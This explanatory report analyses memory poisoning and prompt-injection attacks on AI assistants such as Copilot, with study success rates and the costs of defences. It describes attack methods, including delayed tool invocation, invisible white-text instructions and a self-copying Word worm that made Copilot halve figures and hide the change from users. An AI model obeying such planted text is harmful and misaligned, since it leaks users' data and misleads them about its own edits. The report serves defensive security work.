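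Even when an attack fails, users can learn that they were targeted if the assistant mentions it. In the tests on preferences, Sonnet openly refused the planted request in 42% of the cases where it saved no memory. GPT-5.5 did so in 0.4% of such cases. In the rest, it nearly always answered the question without mentioning the planted request, so its users would not have learned that somebody had targeted them.

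Torres and colleagues tested an attack they call GhostWriter on a simulated office assistant that handles email and calendar invitations. They combined five agent designs with four models and gave each combination a memory of an invented five-day working week. They then sent hostile messages, such as a note claiming that a colleague's email address had changed. The agents saved about 98% of these messages, but they save nearly everything they process, so the figure reflects their design more than the strength of the attack. The exceptions were Mem0 and ExpeL, which rewrite incoming text before saving it and sometimes lost the hostile part.

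Dash and colleagues compared two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, in 3,240 test cases, with both running the model gpt-oss-120b. Averaged across attack types, OpenClaw saved the poisoned content 34% of the time and Hermes 67%. Hermes has looser rules about what to keep, and it condenses its memory sooner. The difference was greatest for false statements that looked like ordinary facts and came with no instruction to save them. OpenClaw saved 8% of these and Hermes 65%.

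The experiment also supports Johann Rehberger's finding with Gemini. OpenClaw followed a plain instruction to save something 18% of the time. The rate rose to 68% with delayed tool invocation, in which the instruction is to act only after the user gives a common reply such as "yes".

### How often does a saved memory change what the assistant does?

The success of memory poisoning depends most on how closely the later request relates to the planted memory. Pulipaka and colleagues opened new conversations, half on a subject close to the planted memory and half on something unrelated. When a language model selected the relevant memories, it retrieved the planted one for 90% to 98% of related requests but only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones.

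Recalled preferences then influenced 42% to 85% of related conversations, depending on the model. Recalled instructions about actions led agents to carry out or attempt the attacker's aim in 60% to 89% of related tasks. For GPT-5.5 and false preferences, the three rates give

$$0.998 \times 0.92 \times 0.54 \approx 0.50.$$

The attack wrote a false preference to memory nearly 100% of the time but succeeded about half the time, even when the user raised the relevant subject. GPT-5.5 never used the false preference in 100 unrelated conversations.

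Pulipaka and colleagues also calculated success rates for the full chain. On related requests, these ranged from 41% to 74% for preferences and from 3% to 66% for actions. The 3% must be Sonnet's, because it rarely saved false memories about actions. Its 60% rate of acting on them is harder to interpret. To test the later steps on equal terms, the researchers asked each model directly to save the false memories, and when a model refused, they used a version that another model had saved. Sonnet refused 43.5% of the memories about actions, so its 60% rate is partly based on memories that it would probably never have saved.

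In the study by Dash and colleagues, a saved entry changed later behaviour 17% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. Combining the two steps for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes, an eightfold difference between agents running on the same model. Hermes places its memory in the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw has to call a search tool to retrieve its memory. This supports Brodt and colleagues' distinction between retrieval-independent and retrieval-dependent persistence, although the poison was in the agent's own memory in both cases.

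The office assistants in the study by Torres and colleagues acted on the poisoned memories about 60% of the time when the user made the request the attacker had planned for. The lowest rate was 28%, for ExpeL running on the small model Llama 3.1 8B. ExpeL treats its memories as examples of past work rather than as established facts, so false facts influenced it less. This also made it very vulnerable to explicit commands. An ordinary prompt injection from an older benchmark succeeded against it 92% of the time but almost always failed against most of the other agents.

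Das and colleagues set a stricter test, counting an attack as successful only if the attacker received an email containing the user's private information. A single hostile email planted an instruction in the assistant's memory. The assistant then handled 100 harmless sessions before the user mentioned finances, health, taxes, a legal matter or an identity document. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the theft succeeded in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the memory design. With GPT-5-mini, the success rate ranged from 15% when the assistant kept a list of saved notes to 85% when it used Mem0. Emails written for GPT-5-mini and sent unchanged to the larger GPT-5 succeeded in 70% of cases with one memory design and in none with another.

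Each of these percentages comes from 20 test cases, four for each of the five subjects. A result of 85% means 17 successes, which is compatible with a true rate from about 62% to 97%. The order of the harmless sessions also made a large difference. Das and colleagues shuffled it 20 times for an assistant that simply kept its recent conversations in the context window. The attack succeeded in every test case in 14 of the shuffles and far less often in the other six.

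### Does the poison fade as memories accumulate?

Das and colleagues saw no steady decline in attack success over 100 sessions, but Yang and colleagues found a steep decline. When they filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations before the attack, the poison affected at most 5.3% of later tasks in any of the five systems. With Letta it affected none, because the system retrieved the poison much less often and the agent never acted on it when it was retrieved.

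The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Yang and colleagues counted every later task on any subject, while Das and colleagues looked only at what happened when the attacker's chosen subject came up. An old note about taxes can still be the best match for a question about taxes, even among thousands of notes about other things.

The MINJA results fit this explanation. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, success against one medical database fell from 69% to 31%. Questions in that database were short and nearly identical from patient to patient, so harmless records often matched the victim's question as well as the hostile ones did. Success against the shopping agent stayed at about 98%. A full memory therefore protects the user mainly when it contains many genuine records on the subject the attacker picked.

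An attacker who can wait can succeed even when the rate per task is low. In the crowded version of the Memora system, the poison affected only 5.3% of later tasks, but at least one task in 45% of runs.

### What defences achieved, and what they cost

The easiest defence to add is an instruction in the system prompt not to save memories from documents. Pulipaka and colleagues found that a simple version cut Gemini's write rate for false preferences from 89% to zero but left GPT-5.5's at 95%. A refined version brought the rate to about 6% or less for all six models. When the researchers let the attacker adapt to the refined prompt, the rate rose to 65% for Kimi-K2.6, 25% for DeepSeek V4-Pro and 15% for GPT-5.5, but stayed at zero for Sonnet and Gemini.

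Marking documents as untrusted had equally uneven results, reducing GPT-5.5's write rate to 5% but leaving GPT-5.4's at 70%. Neither version of the written instruction stopped the models from saving memories when users directly asked them to. This is a narrow check of usefulness because it doesn't cover users who want the assistant to remember something from a document.

Other defences scan incoming text for prompt injections, and Dash and colleagues tested four of them. The best, PromptArmor, caught 68% of the poisoned inputs and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. DataFilter caught 23% and wrongly flagged 53%. Retraining or adapting the scanners to recognise memory poisoning helped only modestly, but made PromptArmor slightly worse.

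PromptArmor did much better against text that contained obvious commands (84%) than against text that looked like normal information (43%). Torres and colleagues found a wider gap when they ran PromptArmor on a ChatGPT model, where it detected 85% of their blunt messages but 6% of the politely worded ones.

A false alarm rate of 1% may also be too high for a mailbox. If a fraction $r$ of incoming messages is hostile, the share of alarms that are genuine is

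$$\frac{0.68\,r}{0.68\,r + 0.01\,(1 - r)}.$$

At a hypothetical rate of one hostile message in a thousand, only about 6% of the alarms would be genuine. An employee who received 100 emails a day would see about one false alarm a day and would probably soon stop reading the alarms.

Dong and colleagues found the same trade-off between precision and coverage. A detection prompt written for their attack on one medical database caught 131 of 135 hostile queries there but none of the 135 aimed at the shopping agent. A general prompt caught 53 of the shopping agent queries but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries to the medical database.

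Torres and colleagues propose a defence called AM-Sentry, which checks each memory before the agent saves it and again before the agent uses it. At its strictest setting, the first check reduced the share of poisoned messages saved to about 15% on three of the four models, but Llama still saved 77%. With both checks running, the full attack succeeded less than 12% of the time on average, or 20% with Llama.

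AM-Sentry reportedly reduced answer quality only slightly. For the agent that Torres and colleagues describe in most detail, scores fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on most models, on a 0-to-1 scale of how closely answers matched a reference. But the attackers in these tests didn't know about AM-Sentry. The prompt defence that Pulipaka and colleagues tested also looked strong on Kimi-K2.6 until the attacker adapted to it and the write rate rose tenfold.

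Das and colleagues did let the attacker adapt to each defence, and they measured usefulness on seven kinds of task, such as recalling a fact or reading and replying to an email. The table shows their results for Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 harmless sessions. Each cell lists the rate of successful theft, then the average success rate on ordinary tasks.

| Defence | List of saved notes | Mem0 | Searchable past chats | Recent chats kept in context |
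|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% / 74% | 80% / 94% | 85% / 99% | 100% / 86% |
| Save only what the user typed | Not applicable | 10% / 76% | 5% / 89% | 5% / 75% |
| Save nothing after reading email | 0% / 54% | 5% / 66% | 5% / 71% | 0% / 57% |
| Limit each memory to 80 characters | 85% / 59% | 20% / 79% | 30% / 89% | Not applicable |
| Block sending after contact with untrusted text | 0% / 51% | 0% / 65% | 0% / 71% | 0% / 57% |

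The length limit was the weakest defence. It made no difference to attacks on the list of saved notes, apparently because an effective instruction fits into 80 characters. Saving only the user's own words worked well, but the assistant could no longer remember a plan it had written for the user. With searchable past chats, the assistant's success rate on tasks that relied on such a plan fell from 95% to 25%.

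Blocking outgoing email guarantees that this kind of theft fails, because ordinary software enforces the rule however the model behaves. The guarantee covers only data leaving through the blocked tools, so the assistant could still give advice based on a false memory. The other zeros in the table are less certain, because an attack that fails in all 20 cases could still have a true success rate as high as 14%.

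This defence limits the assistant more than the averages show. With searchable past chats, the assistant averaged 71% because it did well on five kinds of task and failed completely on the other two, both of which involved sending a message after reading untrusted text. For an email assistant, such tasks include replying to an email, which users would then have to do themselves.

### How closely do the experiments resemble real products?

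Pulipaka and colleagues came closest to testing live products. They took attacks that had already worked in the laboratory and tried them by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 24 of 25 and Kimi-K2.6 in 22 of 25. Because the attacks were chosen for their earlier success, Sonnet's 96% doesn't estimate how often a new attack would succeed. It is also far above Sonnet's rates in the full experiment. The test does show that successful laboratory attacks also work on live sites, at least as far as saving the memory.

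None of the 2026 studies tested Microsoft 365 Copilot or Gemini Enterprise. Some of the software they tested, such as Mem0, is widely used, but a company's product adds filters, notices and permissions that the experiments mostly leave out. The assistant in *Trojan Hippo* could send an email without asking anyone, and the study assumed the attacker knew the assistant's system prompt and memory design. A product that asks the user to approve each outgoing message would have given the victim a chance to stop the theft.

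The system prompt and the way documents are displayed to a model can matter as much as the model itself. Pulipaka and colleagues rebuilt the system prompts of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, largely from leaked copies. GPT-5.5 saved nearly every planted memory in the setting that imitated ChatGPT, but noticeably fewer in those that imitated Claude and Gemini. A vendor could therefore considerably change how often its product saves planted memories by making an unannounced change to a prompt or to how documents are displayed.

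Some experiments may understate the danger. Dash and colleagues delivered the poisoned emails, Slack messages and web pages in a block labelled as untrusted and told the agent to treat them that way, which a real product might not do. An attacker can also send the same message to thousands of people and needs only a few of their assistants to be susceptible.

Reported success rates depend most on the choice of later requests. With GPT-5.5, attacks succeeded on about 50% of related requests and no unrelated ones. If one in 20 of an employee's conversations touched on the planted subject, the false preference would affect 2.5% of all their conversations, and the employee might reasonably find the assistant reliable. But for a supplier who planted a memory about catering, only conversations about catering matter, and the attack would succeed in about half of those.

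## Which measures contain the damage?

A defence can intervene when the assistant saves hostile text, when the software recalls it, when the assistant acts on it, or when someone cleans up afterwards. Filters and model training make attacks less likely to succeed. Ordinary software can block an action regardless of what the model has read, but only if its programmers thought to cover that action.

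Brodt and colleagues rated what the main measures cost. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements:

| Measure | Loss of usefulness | Effort to install | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters that look for injected text | Low | Low | High |
| Training the model on known attacks | Low | High | High |
| Asking the user to confirm | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Fixing the plan before reading outside text | Medium | Medium | Low |
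| Separate searches for vital instructions and for general documents | Low | High | Low |
| Regular memory resets | High | High | Low |

Filters and training need constant upkeep because they rely on recognising hostile text, and attackers keep finding new wording. The other measures don't rely on this, but they make the assistant less convenient to use or take up engineers' time.

### Microsoft's five principles

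In June 2026, Microsoft published five principles for building safe memory:

1. Establish intent and provenance first. The system should save a memory only if the user legitimately wanted it and it suits the service's purpose, and should record where it came from.
2. Enforce boundaries outside the model. Ordinary software, not instructions to the model, should control who and what can reach a memory.
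3. Treat recall as a risk. The system should check a stored memory again for relevance, age and tampering before using it.
4. Give security teams a full record of what changed, when, why and from where, and of attempts to gain access.
5. Keep users in control. They should understand how memory affects their answers and be able to review, edit and delete it.

Microsoft explains the second principle by conceding that "prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary". It presents the principles as the direction it is heading in, so not all of them describe Copilot today. They also cover only memory, not the links, images and fonts through which attacks on Copilot sent data out.

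### When the assistant saves a memory

When Microsoft introduced Copilot's memory, it said that Copilot saved information only if the user clearly intended it to. For example, Copilot would save a memory if told "I prefer Python for all data science tasks", but not if asked for a piece of Python code. Johann Rehberger used documents to make Copilot save memories the user had not asked for. The model had to infer the user's intent from a context window that also contained the attacker's text.

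Microsoft has since described two further checks. Classifiers look for injected instructions and remove them before Copilot saves anything. The second check, Task Adherence, compares each "explicit" memory write with what the user asked for. If the user asked only for a summary, it should catch a memory write that came from an instruction in a web page or document. Microsoft doesn't say whether this check also covers details that Copilot infers from past chats.

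Delayed tool invocation is harder to catch because the user has typed only "yes", and the meaning of that word depends on the question before it. A check that looked only at the user's own words would find no request to save anything and would block the attack. It would also block a user who said yes when the assistant openly offered to save a note. A check that reads the whole conversation can tell these cases apart, but it has to read the attacker's text.

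The promotional links that Microsoft found in early 2026 would pass an intent check, because their prompts look like the user's own request to remember a company. But the software can detect that the text came from a web address rather than the keyboard. A vendor could refuse to save any memory based on such text, and few users would miss being able to save memories through links.

Rehberger recommends that assistants suggest memories for users to approve. This works best when a hostile note looks odd. An employee would probably decline a proposed note about displaying passwords in a web preview, but a busy employee might well accept a note that the firm prefers a certain caterer, because it looks harmless.

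Recording provenance doesn't prevent a bad memory, but it lets later steps treat a note from a stranger's document differently from one the user dictated. Keeping that record accurate is difficult. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes how an agent can "launder" a web page by rewriting it in its own words, after which the note looks like the agent's own work. The software around the model therefore has to attach the label, based on what was in the context window. Let $\ell(x)$ be 1 for text from the user and 0 for text from outside. A cautious rule gives a new memory $m$ the lowest value among all the texts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that the model had before it:

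$$\ell(m) = \min\bigl(\ell(x_1), \dots, \ell(x_n)\bigr).$$

Under this rule, the memory from Rehberger's Einstein biography would get a 0 even though the user had typed "yes", because the document was still in the context window. But anything the user said about their own preferences would also get a 0 if the conversation began with an email.

*MemLineage* (2026) links each memory to the entries it came from, estimates how much each contributed, and adds a cryptographic signature to every entry. A signature could expose a memory that an attacker had written directly into the store, as long as the attacker couldn't obtain the signing key. Unit 42 found that such direct writes were possible on Amazon's AgentCore. A signature would not have exposed the SpAIware memory, because ChatGPT wrote that memory itself and would have signed it.

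Another option is to limit what a memory can contain. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes storing new notes as candidates first. The software would promote them to trusted memory only as structured entries with little authority. A field for the user's preferred language could hold "English" but not an instruction to put passwords in a web address. However, a field for the preferred supplier could still hold the name of an attacker's company. The paper acknowledges that structured memory is less expressive than free text.

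### When the software recalls it

A label is useful only if the model or other software acts on it. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) compared showing labels to the model with having software enforce them. Six models each worked as a back-office assistant for 60 sessions, paying invoices and sending reports for invented companies. Each model encountered 150 planted items in outside documents, such as a false bank account for a supplier. An attack counted as successful if the item later led to a wrong payment or message.

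In the enforced version, software never merged trusted and untrusted memories, and it ranked the user's statements above everything else. Before a payment or message could use an untrusted value, the software showed the user where the value came from and asked for approval. The simulated user wrongly approved a planted value one time in ten. The last column comes from separate runs without an attacker.

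| Model | Attack success, no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Correct without involving the user, no defence → enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% → 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% → 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% → 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% → 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% → 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% → 86% |

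When a model had both a trusted and an untrusted memory and used one of them, it used the trusted one in all 990 cases. Labels failed with some models when only untrusted memories were available. Terra then used one in 145 of 214 requests for a payment or message, and Llama in 347 of 349. Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and Gemini never did. A vendor that only shows labels is therefore relying on how its current model responds to them, which may change with the next upgrade.

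Enforcement depended on the user. Llama kept proposing untrusted values, which triggered many approval prompts. When the user approved half of the bad proposals, attacks on Llama succeeded 15% of the time. No attacks succeeded against Sonnet, Haiku or Gemini, because they requested the missing detail from the user and never proposed the planted one.

Enforcement also meant extra questions for users when nobody was attacking. When a supplier emailed legitimate new bank details, for example, the assistant had to ask the user about them once, and then remembered them as information from the user. With some models, showing labels without enforcing them led to even more questions. Gemini completed only 70% of requests without involving the user, because the system merged the user's answers with untrusted notes. The answers then became untrusted too and eventually expired, so Gemini had to ask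 again.

The planted texts were simple templates that didn't adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker might do better. Enforcement also covered only requests to take an action. It would have stopped Unit 42's travel assistant from sending booking details to an attacker because of a web page it had read earlier, but it would not have changed a recommendation for a caterer, since giving advice moves no money and sends no message.

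Some systems use provenance more gently and rank untrusted memories lower in the search results. If $\operatorname{sim}(q, m)$ measures how well a memory $m$ matches a question $q$, such a system might score it as

$$\operatorname{sim}(q, m) + \lambda\,\ell(m),$$

where $\lambda$ is the bonus for a trusted source. If $\lambda$ is smaller than the gap between two matches, a closely matching false memory still wins. If it is larger, any moderately relevant trusted memory pushes out a useful fact from an email. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) concludes that this kind of bonus had no usable setting, given how similar the memories in its tests were. The study also tried screening memories for hostile content before saving them, and the screen refused none of 360 false statements.

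Checking memories again before use, as Microsoft recommends, has similar limits. A planted note about caterers passes a relevance check whenever the user asks about caterers. A tampering check compares the note with what the assistant saved, so it misses a note that was false when saved. Expiry works better against dormant notes. Motwani's system deleted untrusted memories after 20 sessions, but this removed genuine facts along with planted ones.

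None of these controls would have stopped EchoLeak, ForcedLeak or GeminiJack, which involved no saved memory. Brodt and colleagues suggest having the assistant look up safety-critical instructions in a separate index of checked documents. That would help against a planted file posing as company policy, but the general search would still return an ordinary email like the one in EchoLeak.

### When the assistant acts

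Restricting outgoing links and images is the most common fix in the reported cases. Most vendors used a list of approved domains, but attackers got around such lists through an expired domain, a Microsoft service that fetched other addresses, and a looser list for fonts. Copilot's lists varied with the application hosting it. Rehberger therefore concludes in his Embrace The Red account that companies that make embeddable AI components need to tell hosts which protections to supply.

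Rehberger recommends a stricter check that Google and OpenAI use. The assistant opens an address automatically only if the company's search engine already lists that exact address as public. An address that ends in a victim's password wouldn't be listed, so the assistant wouldn't open it. This check would probably have prevented ForcedLeak, where the domain was approved but the address contained customers' details. Rehberger doesn't think Copilot has such a check yet.

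Small leaks remain possible, because an attacker can learn something from which public page the assistant opens. With $k$ listed pages to choose from, the choice reveals at most

$$\log_2 k$$

bits per request. With 64 pages that is six bits, enough for one character of a typical password. A login code could leak in a few requests, while a long contract would take thousands. Radware's ZombieAgent attack used addresses prepared in advance in much this way. A check on automatic requests also does nothing about links that the user clicks, as in the Slack AI attack.

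Limiting tools and permissions reduces what a hijacked assistant can reach. OpenAI's guide for employers, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), warns that a valid login doesn't establish which actions an agent may take, and that security teams need to check on whose behalf it is acting. Most of the workplace attacks exploited that gap. In one, a hostile Word document made Copilot search the victim's mailbox for a login code. Copilot had permission to search the mailbox, but nobody had asked it to. The theft would have failed if Copilot had been able to read only the open document, but users then couldn't have drafted reports from their emails, which is a main reason for buying the product.

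An assistant can also plan all its steps from the user's request alone, before it reads anything untrusted, so that text it reads later can't add new ones. If the user asks for the main points of an email, the plan is to open that email and write an answer. A fixed plan would have blocked the search for other messages in the 2024 attack on Copilot and the extra searches in GeminiJack.

A fixed plan would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the attack added no steps. Copilot searched and answered as planned, and the answer carried the stolen text out. Planted text can also change the details of a planned step, such as the address a reply goes to. According to Brodt and colleagues, attackers developed delayed tool invocation to get around fixed plans, since the user's next message starts a new plan. Fixed plans also rule out some reasonable requests, such as "read Anna's email and do what she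 asks", because the assistant can't plan the steps before it reads the email.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta published its Agents Rule of Two in October 2025 as a stopgap until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. It limits an unsupervised agent to two of three properties per session: untrustworthy input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the power to change state or communicate externally. The developer chooses which one to give up. In Meta's example, an email assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, or work in a test environment with no private data. It could also read all mail and keep its access to private data, but send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person had checked the draft. An agent may also switch properties during a session, for example by researching a question on the open web and then moving to internal systems, provided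 it loses the ability to communicate externally.

Another of Meta's examples is a travel assistant much like the one Unit 42 built. It reads the web and has access to the user's private details, so it requires confirmation before making a booking and opens only addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones it has constructed itself. The restriction on addresses would have stopped Unit 42's attack. Meta's coding agent keeps its access to internal systems but filters what it reads by author. This could have kept out the comment that poisoned Windsurf's memory, if the filter had identified the author as an outsider.

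This per-session count misses untrusted content carried over in saved memories, but provenance labels could correct that. The software would treat any session that loads a memory with $\ell(m) = 0$ as having untrustworthy input, even if the agent reads nothing new from outside. An assistant that handles mail every day would then need supervision nearly all the time.

Meta acknowledges that users may blindly confirm a warning, and that the rule is hard to apply to background processes, where asking a person is disruptive.

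### Cleaning up afterwards

An employer can't remove a planted memory without knowing it exists. In April 2026, Microsoft still stated in its documentation that Purview, its compliance system, did not record memory actions. Rehberger argued that turning memory on by default without audit logs was indefensible when outside content could change how the assistant behaved. In June, Microsoft announced that Copilot does record memory updates in a company's audit logs. Security staff can search for these updates in Defender and Sentinel, Microsoft's monitoring products, using a field called MemoryUpdated.

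The new record would have helped most with Rehberger's attack on Copilot, where the only trace for the user was a small notice on screen. An investigator can now see when a memory changed and compare that time with Copilot's other logs. According to Microsoft, those logs list who used Copilot, when, and which files and sites it drew on. If a memory changed a minute after Copilot read a supplier's brochure, the brochure may be the source. If the attack used delayed tool invocation, the investigator has to search further back. Microsoft describes a full trail, from the source through the memory to its effect on later answers, as a goal.

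Logs of memory updates help less if the attacker has deleted the memory and nobody kept its text. In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) listed a feature in development that would preserve earlier versions of Copilot memories for investigations, and planned to release it in September. The feature would let investigators read a memory that an attacker had planted and then erased.

Deleting memories in Microsoft 365 Copilot takes different steps depending on how Copilot stored them:

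- Saved memories stay until the user deletes them. An administrator who switches memory off stops Copilot from using them but doesn't remove them, so they could presumably return if someone switched it on again.
- Details that Copilot inferred from chats disappear within seven days once the user has deleted every chat that mentioned them. If someone turns off the chat history setting, Copilot deletes all such details after 30 days.
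- Custom instructions, which the user writes as standing preferences, don't show up in administrators' searches. The user has to export them by hand.

Administrators can find saved and inferred memories with eDiscovery, a search tool for legal and compliance work, and delete them with a separate tool, Graph Explorer. The next summary might plant the memory again unless they also remove the email or document that planted it.

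Finding everything that came from one bad source is harder. In Motwani's enforced system, withdrawing a source removed every memory it had influenced. This works only if the record of where each memory came from survives when the agent writes notes. Without that record, someone has to judge each note by its content.

The alternative is to erase the assistant's entire memory regularly. Brodt and colleagues discuss systems that continually reset themselves and change their storage keys so that an attacker's changes don't last. If a company cleared its assistants' memories every 30 days, a memory planted on a random day would last 15 days on average. But employees would have to teach their assistants the same preferences every month, and the resets wouldn't remove a malicious email from the mailbox.

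### The Word document that copies itself

Håkon Måløy's attack on Copilot for Word is a hard test for all these measures, because it needs neither a saved memory nor a way to send data out. He published it in En Klype Salt on 28 July 2026, while it still worked. The attacker shares a document with instructions in small white text on a white background. The reader can't see them, but Copilot strips colour and font size before it passes the text to the model.

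In the demonstration, when an employee used the document as source material for a new report, the instructions made Copilot halve every financial figure and hide a copy of the instructions in the new report. According to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*, the planted text described the copying as source tracking and readable formatting, and Copilot mentioned neither change to the user. The same thing happens when a colleague drafts from the new report, even if the original file is gone. The employee doesn't have to attach the document, since Copilot may find it while searching their OneDrive.

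Måløy reported the attack on 6 March. Microsoft released a new editing feature on 3 April, and on 9 April he confirmed that it blocked his original wording but got a reworded version through. On 14 July Microsoft moved Copilot for Word to a newer model, GPT-5.5, and the next day he reproduced the attack with the newer GPT-5.6. Måløy found that the attack still worked with every current safeguard in place. Microsoft told The Register that it had "addressed the findings", which may be true of the particular wordings he had reported. Willison (2026) was not surprised that no fix covered the whole class of attack.

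Måløy argues that a model has to read hostile text to judge it, and by then the text is already influencing the judgement. A second model that inspects the first one's input has the same problem. The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* quotes him describing this arrangement as "LLMs all the way down". This is a strong argument against relying on such a filter to stop every attack, but a filter may still help because an attacker has to fool both models with the same text.

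Filters may matter more for the spread than for the first infection. Each new copy requires someone to draft or edit with Copilot while the poisoned file is in the context window. Suppose employees use each poisoned document in $n$ further drafts on average, and the instructions copy themselves successfully with probability $p$. Each poisoned document then produces an average of

$$R = np$$

new ones. With invented values of $n = 5$ and $p = 0.5$, $R$ is 2.5 and the number of poisoned files grows quickly. If a filter cut $p$ to 0.1, $R$ would fall to 0.5, and one poisoned document would lead to a total of about two, counting itself, before the chain died out. The filter would have contained the worm without preventing the first false report.

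The limits that ordinary software enforces mostly don't stop this attack. It sends no data out, so restricting links doesn't help. The user asked for a document and Copilot wrote one, so the attack also passes defenses that fix the assistant's plan in advance or check its actions against the request. The Rule of Two requires human approval because the task combines outside text, company figures and a changed document, but the employee who approves the draft can't see the white text and may not remember the correct figures.

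Before a document reaches the model, software could remove any text that a human reader can't see. That would stop this version of the attack, but not one written as a visible paragraph of plausible guidance, like the EchoLeak email. Brodt and colleagues also describe programs that compare a model's input with its output and flag instructions that copy themselves. These programs work only after the first infection. False alarms also seem likely, because reports often quote their sources. Måløy proposes that generated documents carry a record of their sources and of the model's edits. A company could then trace which reports had drawn on the poisoned file, though the record wouldn't prevent an infection.

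### What an employer can do, and what only the vendor can

An employer can switch off Copilot's memory for everyone or for selected staff, such as those who approve payments. It can disconnect mailboxes, drives and tools that an assistant doesn't need, and set up alerts for memory changes that occur after an outside document is opened. It should also check whether a vendor's fix depends on a setting. iTnews reports that Microsoft's fix for three flaws Måløy found in Outlook's Copilot works only if the employer has turned on a flag that marks external senders. One of those flaws meant an outside email could make Copilot put internal material into a reply to the attacker.

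Måløy and Microsoft both advise staff to check source documents before drafting with Copilot and to check the result before sharing it. The Next Web remarks that this is "not far from doing the work yourself". It might be more practical to compare figures, bank details and recipients with the original source, since an unnoticed change to those would do the most harm.

A company that builds its own assistant, for example on Amazon Bedrock, can do much more because it decides which addresses the assistant may open, what goes into the assistant's summaries, and whether a memory from a web page can trigger a payment.

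Customers of a finished product such as Copilot depend on the vendor for these measures. Only Microsoft can label each memory with its source, enforce those labels, stop hidden text from reaching the model, or add a stricter check on outgoing addresses. When Måløy published the Word attack, he knew of no complete fix that customers could apply.
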